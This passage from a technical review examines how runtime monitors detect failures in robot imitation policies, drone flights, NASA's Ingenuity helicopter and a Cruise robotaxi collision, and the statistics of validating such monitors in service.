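Much of the recent hardware evidence comes from robot arms that learned by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions from camera images and joint positions. Training uses no reward, and the robot computes none afterward, so a person must judge whether each attempt succeeded. These tests measure how well a monitor detects task failure, which can happen while every motor and sensor works properly. Flights with staged engine and control-surface faults come closer to testing whether a monitor can detect a loss of coupling.

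### Flagging a failing attempt

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup that later studies largely share. The robot has a fixed time to complete its task. At each step, the monitor uses the observations and actions so far to decide whether the attempt will fail if the robot carries on. An alarm at any point counts as a detection if the attempt fails and as a false alarm if it succeeds, so false-alarm rates are per attempt.

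Most builders set the alarm threshold using only recordings of successful attempts, and they have few of these on hardware. With conformal calibration, the lowest false-alarm rate that ten successes can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing 5% requires at least 19 successes, but Agia and colleagues aimed for 5% with ten.

These studies measure detection time from the start of the attempt. A short time means an early alarm, but it does not show how much warning the alarm gave before the robot dropped or jammed something.

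### Plans that change from moment to moment

Agia and colleagues tested a one-armed mobile robot that had to push a chair under a table. Its policy planned 16 actions, carried out the first four, then planned again, so successive plans overlapped by 12 actions. Because each plan is a random draw, the policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right from the same image. A difference between two single plans is therefore weak evidence of trouble.

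The STAC measure draws a large batch of plans from the policy at each planning step, 256 in the chair test. It compares the distribution of actions in this batch with that in the previous batch, over the time steps both cover, and adds the difference to a running total for the attempt. The total grows quickly if the policy keeps switching between courses of action.

STAC misses failures in which the policy consistently does the wrong thing. The full monitor, Sentinel, therefore also sends the video so far to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, along with the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o classifies whether the robot is failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or GPT-4o detects a failure.

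| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With ten failures, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for eight detections out of ten is 44% to 97%. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so its detection time of 12.9 seconds is unlikely to include that wait.

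Adding up scores from the start of an attempt also gives longer attempts higher totals. A failing robot often continues until the time limit, so its total keeps growing after a successful attempt would have ended. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) concludes that cumulative scores detect failures mainly because failed attempts last longer. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean detection time of 352 steps for STAC in a simulated task where successful attempts averaged 151 steps. A threshold that varied over the attempt reduced the mean detection time to 119 steps. A plain timer set to the length of the longest successful attempt would be a useful control for any cumulative score.

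### Unfamiliar observations

Xu and colleagues ran tests on two Franka robot arms. In one task, the arms folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table. In the other, one arm set a fallen cup upright while the other wiped up the spill. To provoke failures, the researchers pulled the towel away after the first fold, started with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, or supplied a green cloth instead of the white and grey ones used in the demonstrations.

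They compared eight scores, most of which rate how unfamiliar the current observation is. The most consistent was logpZO, which uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into numbers resembling standard random noise. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers, which tend to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

Xu and colleagues took the best score in each hardware setting, and the balanced accuracy of these scores averaged about 74%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, so chance is 50%. The 74% average is optimistic because an operator would have to choose the score before seeing the results. Some settings had only two failures among 20 attempts, so the detection rate there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

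False alarms rose sharply when conditions changed. With thresholds set under normal conditions, some scores flagged almost every attempt with the crumpled towel or the green cloth, including the successful ones. The robot could still complete the task, but often slowly or with jerky movements. Setting new thresholds from successful attempts under the changed conditions helped, but an operator would first have to notice the change and record those attempts, which defeats much of the purpose of a monitor.

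### Requiring two warning signs

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the observations stay unfamiliar and the policy's plans stay uncertain over a window of recent steps.

To measure unfamiliarity, it uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful attempts. Their outputs tend to differ on observations unlike those in the training data.

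To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans, sorts the planned hand positions into cells, and computes the entropy across the cells. If half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, they fill two cells and the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 15 cells, the entropy is 3.9 bits. The variance could be equally large in both cases, even though the policy has two clear options in the first.

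The researchers tested FIPER on a Franka arm that folded a rope into a pretzel shape. They calibrated it on ten successes and tested it on ten failures and ten successes, all with the rope moved or twisted from its usual position. FIPER detected every failure and raised false alarms in 30% of the successes. On average, the alarm came at about step 23 of the 70 allowed. The entropy score alone also detected every failure, at about step 9, but raised false alarms in 36% of the successes.

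Two of the ten failures came from twisting the rope around its own axis. The twist changed how the rope bent, and one end sprang back after the robot put it down. The first camera image shows nothing unusual, and the fault appears only in how the rope responds to an ordinary movement. This is the closest of these manipulation tests to a change in dynamics, but two failures are too few to estimate a detection rate.

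Across five tasks, three of them simulated, an alarm that required both signs detected 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. An alarm on either sign detected all failures but flagged 95% of successes. Both results use a threshold without a formal guarantee. The two conformal thresholds lowered false alarms to 16% and 13%, still above the target rates of 1% to 10%, and detection fell to 72% and 59%. The guarantee covers only familiar conditions, and most test attempts took place under changed ones.

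Römer and colleagues also ran FIPER on Agia and colleagues' chair recordings, where its balanced accuracy was 96%, compared with 88% for STAC. For every method, they chose the window length and threshold type that performed best across the test environments, so the figures are somewhat higher than an operator should expect.

### Activations inside the policy

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict failure from the last-layer activations of a vision-language-action model. They recorded 30 successful and 30 failed attempts by a Franka arm at each of 13 tasks, 780 in total. They trained the network on data from ten tasks and used the other three to test whether it worked on new tasks.

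On the real robot, the simpler of the two networks ranked first among the methods compared. In the examples of failed attempts, it raised the alarm after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, so it was detecting failures in progress rather than predicting them. The method also needs recordings of failures, which an operator may not have.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid training on failures. Their probe is a weighted sum of activations that estimates what fraction of the task remains. They fit it to successful demonstrations, in which the remaining fraction falls steadily from 1 to 0. The monitor subtracts the fraction that should remain at that time in an average successful attempt:

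score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the elapsed time and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If μ is 40 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 30 seconds. If the probe estimates 60%, the score is 0.35, which means that the robot is behind schedule.

The formula includes elapsed time, so the score would rise by 0.025 per second even if the probe gave the same estimate at every step. This helps detect a stalled robot, but it can also inflate the AUROC, as in the earlier before-and-after comparisons, because Bhardwaj and colleagues counted all steps after the moment of failure as faulty.

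The probe was tested on six tasks with a Franka arm, using ten successful and ten failed attempts at each. The detection rates were measured in a simulator. With false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, the probe detected 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. SAFE's simpler network detected 8% by the halfway point and 77% by the end.

### What access to the policy adds

The monitors differ in what an operator needs from the supplier of the policy. GPT-4o in the chair test needed only the camera video and a description of the task. STAC and FIPER's entropy score need a running copy of the policy that they can query repeatedly, because the interaction stream contains only the plan the robot carried out. SAFE and the progress probe use the policy's activations, so they need access to its internals. The original versions of logpZO and FIPER's novelty score also need this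 access because they reuse the policy's image encoder.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all these levels of access on the same 120 hardware attempts. For the comparison from images alone, they ran lopO, a density score related to logpZO, on features from a general-purpose image network. They also included Robometer, a separate four-billion-parameter model that judges progress from robot video. The table gives the unweighted average of the six tasks' AUROC values, each computed over individual steps. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 combinations.

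| Monitor | What it reads | Trained on all tasks | Tested on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| lopO | images | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| FIPER's novelty score | images | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | video | 0.70 | not tested |
| STAC | repeated plans | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| FIPER's entropy score | repeated plans | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SAFE, simpler network | activations | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | activations | 0.76 | 0.69 |
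| Progress probe | activations | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The published averages for the first column are different, at 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for logpZO. They reverse the order of the two and do not match the values for the individual tasks. The published averages for unseen tasks do match.

On familiar tasks, the best activation monitor scored 0.13 higher than the best simple image monitor. With ten failures and ten successes per task, an average over six tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the gain is plausible but not certain. The gain was 0.06 over Robometer, which uses only video but had failures in its training data. Querying the policy for more plans gave no advantage in this test.

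Access to activations saves time. The progress probe took 0.026 milliseconds per evaluation, while Robometer took 550. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten plans instead of one made one vision-language-action model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, while reading activations added less than 1% to the running time.

The probe's lead on unseen tasks depends partly on one odd result. On a coffee-bean pouring task, its AUROC was 0.26 when its training data included the task and 0.84 when they did not. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much, but this does not explain why the probe did well without training on the task. A robot that spills beans may also finish on schedule, in which case a measure of progress would have little to detect.

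Each of these five studies ranks its own method first, and the methods often did worse when others tested them. STAC detected 80% of failures in its original chair test. In the rope test of Römer and colleagues, it detected 69% and raised false alarms in 36% of successes. SAFE's simpler network ranked first on Gu and colleagues' robot but was close to chance on the six tasks of Bhardwaj and colleagues. The result for logpZO in the table is more credible because its developers did not run that test.

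No monitor in the table compares a command with the motion that follows it. The table therefore shows what internal access adds to judging images or plans, but not whether it would improve on a monitor that compares commands with motion.

### Engine and control-surface faults in flight

A stuck aileron directly breaks the coupling between commands and motion, because the aircraft no longer responds to a roll command as it did before. *ALFA* (2019) records autonomous flights by a fixed-wing drone with sudden mid-flight faults. According to *UAV-SEAD* (2026), it is the most widely used dataset of drone anomalies and includes complete engine failures and stuck rudders, ailerons and elevators. A conventional autopilot, not a learned policy, flew the aircraft, but the recordings resemble an agent's stream of actions and observations. *Diffuse to Detect* (2025) lists their channels, which include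 throttle and aileron outputs, commanded and measured velocity, rotation rates, acceleration and estimated wind.

A monitor could use these channels to learn to predict the normal roll rate from the aileron command, the airspeed and the previous roll rate. If the aileron sticks, the autopilot may command more and more roll without the measured rate responding, and the residual grows. The autopilot might instead hold the wings level with other control surfaces. The attitude would then look almost normal, as the cart's position did under integral control, but the relation between command and response would still be wrong. Gusts make detection harder because they roll the aircraft without a command.

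*TGTV* (2026) counts 36 flights with faults, ten without and one with no reliable label. The labels cover 23 engine faults, eight aileron faults, four rudder faults and two elevator faults, and a flight can have more than one. *UAV-SEAD* instead gives 24 actuator faults, but this figure probably includes the fault-free flights, because it equals the total of 47 flights minus the 23 engine faults.

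The recordings are too short to establish a low false-alarm rate. The 47 flights last 79 minutes in total. If the ten fault-free flights are of average length, they provide about 17 minutes of data. A monitor that raised no false alarms in that time could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 11 per hour, at 95% confidence. Normal flight before each fault adds some data, but even 79 minutes without a false alarm would only lower this limit to 2.3 per hour.

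The detector in *TGTV* learns from the fault labels, using four-second windows that start half a second apart. Testing such a detector measures how well it recognises kinds of fault that were in its training data. Neighbouring windows share seven eighths of their data, so all the windows from one flight have to go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the detector is tested on data almost identical to its training data. With only two elevator labels, keeping one elevator fault for the test leaves at most one for training.

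ALFA also lacks sensor faults and gradual errors, as its creators acknowledge, and these include some of the hardest faults to detect. *UAV-SEAD* describes a dataset with milder damage, UAV-FD, which contains drone flights with chipped propeller blades. The chips reduce an actuator's performance without stopping it.

### What hardware adds and what remains staged

A monitor on a physical robot has to keep up with the robot's movements, whereas a simulation can be paused while the monitor calculates. In Xu and colleagues' timing test, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO, and they left STAC out of their robot trials because it was too slow. Monitors may also be less accurate on physical robots. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the average AUROC over individual steps fell from 0.89 in simulation to 0.76 in physical tests for logpZO, from 0.85 to 0.63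 for FIPER's novelty score, and from 0.89 to 0.58 for SAFE's simpler network. The tasks also differed, so these drops can't be attributed to hardware alone.

Real ropes, towels and wind behave in ways that a simulator may not reproduce, but the experimenters still decide what goes wrong. Xu and colleagues chose the green cloth and when to pull the towel. ALFA's faults are abrupt, and its average flight lasts under two minutes, too short for a bearing to wear or a sensor to drift with the seasons. Records of machines in long service are more likely to show such gradual changes.

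Experimenters also choose how many failures a test contains, which affects the share of alarms that are correct. Half of the attempts in the rope test failed, so if a monitor detects every failure and flags 30% of successes, 77% of its alarms are correct. Under normal conditions, one of Xu and colleagues' policies folded the towel in 96% of 50 attempts. At a 4% failure rate, about 12% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

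## Records of systems in service and the problem of validation

No one selects the failures that happen in service, so records of them can show what a monitor would have to handle outside a test. Two failures have detailed technical accounts: one during a helicopter flight on Mars in 2021, and a robotaxi collision in 2023. Neither account describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The helicopter had a conventional controller, and the car combined a learned model of other road users' movements with separate planning software.

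### A lost camera image on Mars

On 22 May 2021, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter lost a single image from its navigation camera during its sixth flight. The chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains what followed in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Ingenuity measured its own acceleration and rotation, estimated its position, velocity and attitude from them, and adjusted its controls 500 times per second. Small errors in such estimates add up, so the software corrected them using 30 images of the ground per second. It used each image's timestamp to predict where recognisable features should appear, then adjusted the estimates based on the difference between the predicted and actual locations.

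An image disappeared about 54 seconds into the flight, and every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp, so the software kept correcting errors that did not exist. For the rest of the flight, the helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees. The controller made large corrections, and power use jumped repeatedly. The helicopter still landed within about 5 metres of its target.

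The software used the residual, the difference between predicted and actual feature locations, to estimate the helicopter's motion. After the lost image, timestamp errors caused part of that residual. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*, the navigation algorithm did not detect these errors. Grip does not say whether any other onboard check raised an alarm.

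A stream monitor would have had to notice a small timing error. Grip does not give its size, but if it was one frame interval, or 1/30 of a second, the helicopter would have moved 13 centimetres in that time at its planned speed of 4 metres per second. While the helicopter flies straight at constant speed, two successive images with the same timing error still show the ground moving by the right amount, so the error would be hard to see in the data. It would matter more when the helicopter brakes or tilts. Delayed readings were also among the hardest faults to detect in LunarLander.

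The swings were much larger, and a limit on tilt or power might have caught them. However, Grip gives no time series of these readings, so his account does not show how soon after the lost image they would have crossed a given threshold, or how often the same threshold would have raised false alarms on earlier flights.

It is also unclear what an alarm should have triggered. The helicopter could not simply stop, and radio signals take minutes to reach Earth. The software could have ignored the camera, as it always did in the last phase of a landing. On this flight the swings ended when it did so, which supports Grip's diagnosis. But errors in the position estimate build up quickly without the camera, so ignoring it earlier would also have been risky.

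### What stopped the Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes, and the following timeline comes from a redacted version of its analysis that Cruise (2024) made public in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

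| Seconds after impact | What the car registered or did |
|---|---|
| 0 | The collision detector registers an impact but places it on the car's side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to find a place to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates as the pedestrian's body resists the motion |
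| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation has departed from that of the other wheels, and the car enters a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The collision detector located an impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors used for tracking had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The detector therefore reported a side impact, and the software responded to side impacts by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. In a recall filing published by NHTSA, the United States road-safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that the collision detection subsystem could cause an unwanted pullover after a collision.

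The check that ended the movement compared the wheels with one another. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars* quotes the company's investigation report, which says that a diagnostic indicated a failed wheel speed sensor. Exponent found no evidence of a sensor failure. The left rear wheel was in fact spinning on the pedestrian's leg, so the alarm was justified but its stated cause was wrong.

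The diagnosis was wrong, but stopping was still the right response. Cruise ranked degraded states on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 3, the car pulls over, which it was already trying to do. At level 4, it slows gradually to a stop, and at level 5 it stops quickly in its lane. If the software had ranked the supposed sensor failure at level 3, the car might have kept moving despite the alarm. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the state the car entered calls for gradual slowing. The car took three seconds to stop.

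The wheel comparison is a simple coupling check, because the wheels of a car moving straight ahead should turn at about the same speed. It took effect 4 seconds after the car moved off. The anti-lock brakes and traction control had responded earlier, but both also activate in ordinary driving on slippery roads, so a car that stopped each time would often stop needlessly. Their activation is more suspicious after an impact. Koopman argues that the car had enough information about a probable collision with a pedestrian to wait for approval from remote staff before moving again.

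Neither Exponent's analysis of this incident nor Koopman's tests a learned stream monitor on it. Such a monitor might have flagged the impact, the wheel speeds, both or neither. It would also have needed to trigger a suitable response, since the car's own detector registered the collision at once and the software still moved the car.

### Records from learned controllers

Failure records from reinforcement-learning controllers in service would be more direct evidence. Behdin and colleagues describe two such systems in some detail, but both keep learning, and the published results are about performance. Lyft's driver matching brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year, and developers accepted Cursor Tab's suggestions 28% more often. Behdin and colleagues do not give the number of malfunctions or any monitor's output for either system, and they do not describe faults in the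 balloon and tokamak controllers that they list as examples of fixed policies. Good average performance does not show that a monitor is reliable, because the monitor may never have had anything to detect.

### How many failures and hours a validation needs

Suppose an operator wants to show that a monitor detects more than 90% of failures. If its true detection rate were exactly 90%, it would detect n independent failures in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 29. The operator therefore needs 29 failures without a miss to show a rate above 90% at 95% confidence. With one miss, the number rises to 46. Showing a rate above 99% takes 299 failures without a miss.

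If a machine fails once per 10,000 hours, 29 failures take 290,000 hours on average. That is 33 years for one machine, or four months for a fleet of 100. Serious failures may be much rarer. The San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, according to the company's investigation report. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate 29 injuries would take about 145 million miles, and no operator could accept that many injuries for the sake of a test.

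The 29 failures also have to represent the failures the operator cares about. If 25 are stuck valves and four are drifting sensors, detecting all 29 is weak evidence about sensor drift, because four detections out of four show only that the detection rate for drift is above 47%.

False alarms require a similar calculation. If they occur independently at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−T/1,000). This falls to 5% at about 3,000 hours, or four months of continuous running. An operator who records no false alarms in that time can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. With one false alarm, the same claim requires about 4,700 hours. Twenty machines could accumulate 3,000 hours in just over six days, but only under that week's weather and workload, so the result might not hold in another season.

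The hours of operation used to measure a monitor's false alarm rate must be free of faults, which is hard to establish on a real machine. An alarm during apparently normal operation may be false, or it may be the only sign of a fault that nobody has found.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a machine fails once per 10,000 hours, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 10,000 hours, the monitor raises on average 0.9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real. Detecting every failure would raise this share to 1.0%, so further improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

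The following table keeps the failure and detection rates the same. Its last column gives the amount of alarm-free operation needed to show that false alarms are at least as rare as stated.

| False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Alarm-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 0.9% | 300 (12 days) |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 8% | 3,000 (4 months) |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 47% | 30,000 (3.4 years) |
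| 1 per 100,000 hours | 90% | 300,000 (34 years) |

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the first row, the operator responds to about 111 false alarms for each failure detected. This is worthwhile if each response means looking at a screen for a minute and the failure would destroy a compressor, but probably not if each response shuts down a plant. Frequent false alarms also train operators to disregard alerts, as Mittag and colleagues warn.

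### When did the failure begin?

Measuring detection latency requires a known onset, which real faults often lack. A bearing, for example, wears for months before it seizes. Even for the Cruise collision, whose timeline is accurate to fractions of a second, the latency depends on how the fault is defined. The alarm came 5.8 seconds after the impact, 4.0 seconds after the car moved off and 2.0 seconds after traction control activated.

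Without a recorded onset, an early warning also looks the same as a chance alarm. Suppose an operator counts a failure as detected if the monitor raised an alarm in the 72 hours before it. A monitor that raises alarms at random, once per 100 hours on average, would be credited with detecting 51% of failures. The operator should therefore fix the length of the window in advance and compare the result with randomly chosen 72-hour periods that were not followed by a failure. If alarms are just as common in those periods, the result is no evidence that the monitor can warn of failures.

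### Interventions that hide the outcome

Acting on a correct alarm can remove the evidence that it was correct. Suppose ten machines are about to fail, and a monitor flags nine of them. Engineers stop those nine and replace the worn parts, and the tenth machine fails. The failure log now contains only the failure that the monitor missed, so the monitor's detection rate appears to be zero. If nobody examines the replaced parts, the nine correct alarms may also be recorded as false.

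Statisticians call such records censored, because observation ended before the outcome. The record of the Cruise car's pullover is censored because the car stopped partway through. Koopman notes that it might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet, the distance the software allowed for finding a place to stop. However, remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, and nobody can know whether they or another check would have stopped the car sooner. By contrast, nobody intervened in Ingenuity's flight, so the telemetry covers the whole course of the fault, although a database that listed only outcomes would record a safe landing.

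Operators can recover some of the missing evidence by inspecting every machine after an alarm and recording what they find. Where a failure would be harmless, they could also ignore a random sample of alarms and see which machines fail. This would be unacceptable for a robotaxi, or for a gas plant where a failure could injure people.

### What operators publish

A detailed public record can still lack the relevant data. Exponent's published analysis omits confidential business information, including much of the description of how the collision detector worked. Exponent also relied on data the company supplied and states that it cannot guarantee their accuracy or completeness.

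Early accounts can leave out the facts that matter most for evaluating a monitor. According to the investigation report that Cruise filed, the company told reporters that its car had stopped completely immediately after the impact, and kept saying so for hours after senior staff had learned of the second movement. The first public report of the dragging appeared on 6 October. A researcher who compiled incidents from the first days of coverage would have missed both the second movement and the alarm that ended it.

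Public records are also a selective sample. This accident received a long technical investigation because it was severe and led to the suspension of the company's permit. Failures that a monitor stopped early seldom get such attention, so published incidents probably overrepresent failures that monitors missed or caught late. A detection rate calculated from them would be too low, and nobody can determine by how much without the unpublished cases.

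### Staged faults and real ones

Staged tests avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter knows when the fault begins, controls the outcome and can repeat the fault. But they cannot show that the staged faults resemble real ones. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out hardware degradation, compound faults and real sensor noise, and that the experimenters set the start of every fault in advance.

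Ingenuity's failure most closely resembles delayed readings, one of the faults the researchers staged. But they excluded delayed readings from four of their six tasks because the effect shrank as they increased the delay.

In the robotaxi's case, Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A blocked view, a wrongly located impact and a mislabelled map combined to produce a dangerous movement while every component worked as built. Koopman calls such cases functional insufficiencies, meaning the design itself was inadequate for the situation. Experimenters who disable sensors and actuators one at a time would not create this combination.

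The incident is also somewhat encouraging. A diagnostic for wheel speed sensors responded to a person trapped under the car, which it was presumably not designed to detect. A check on whether measurements are consistent with each other can respond to causes that its designer never considered. However, one case doesn't show how often such checks miss other unforeseen failures.

### Ways to validate a monitor in service

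An operator can first run the monitor silently beside the existing system, recording its alarms without acting on them. This measures the false-alarm rate on the actual machine, including the effect of any drift in the scores as the machine ages. It also keeps the new monitor's alarms from changing the outcome, though the existing safety system may still intervene. Failures remain rare during silent operation, so the operator will usually know the false-alarm rate long before the detection rate. The operator has to decide beforehand what to do if a silent alarm looks serious, since ignoring it could endanger people and acting on it changes the test.

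A later trial can test whether acting on alarms helps. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between an old and a new system over successive periods, before it introduced its new matching algorithm everywhere. Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, so differences show up quickly. Rates of rare failures are much harder to compare. If a machine fails once per 10,000 hours without the monitor and half as often with it, an experiment that divides its time equally between the two would need about 70 failures, or about 900,000 machine-hours, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

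Replaying old logs is faster than testing monitors on live systems. Engineers can run several monitors on the same recordings and count the alarms before known failures and during ordinary operation. The logs must contain what the monitor would have received. If a logging program had replaced Ingenuity's faulty timestamps with correct ones, the replay would not contain the fault. Engineers also need to set the thresholds before they look at the failures, or the result will show only that some threshold would have worked. Replay can show when an alarm would have come, but not what would have happened if someone had acted on it.

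Engineers can stage faults in a system in service to get the known onset times that logs lack. At a cooling plant, for example, an engineer could add an error to one temperature reading for ten minutes while an independent sensor is used to keep the plant within its safety limits. Both the monitor and the controller have to receive the altered reading, as they would with a real fault. Such a test checks the whole chain from sensor to operator, and 29 repetitions without a miss would show a detection rate above 90% for that fault under those conditions. Only safe, reversible faults can be tested this way, and some of them, such as a constant sensor offset, may leave no trace in the stream for even a good monitor to detect.

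Testing a monitor on fault types that its developers have not seen is a partial substitute for testing it on unforeseen failures. Mittag and colleagues recommend it because developers can tune new detectors to a published set of faults. An independent tester could keep several types secret until the developers have finalized the monitor and its threshold. The sample size is then the number of fault types, not the number of runs. If a monitor detected all of nine hidden types, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that it detects more than 72% of types, but only if the nine were a random sample of the types that occur in service. In practice, they would be types that the tester thought of and could produce.

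Shared incident data could supply real failures faster than one operator can collect them. In the United States, manufacturers and operators have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to the federal regulator since 2021. The company's filings after the San Francisco accident included reports under this rule. Crash reports alone cannot validate a monitor, because they leave out failures that ended without a crash and alarms that were not followed by a failure. Researchers would also need the interaction stream before each failure, the time and threshold of every alarm, and the total hours of operation.

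Pooling can also hide differences between machines. If a monitor detects every failure on one type of machine and 80% on another, combining equal numbers of failures from each gives a detection rate of 90%, which is wrong for both. Reports would therefore have to identify the machine and its software version, which a company may regard as confidential.
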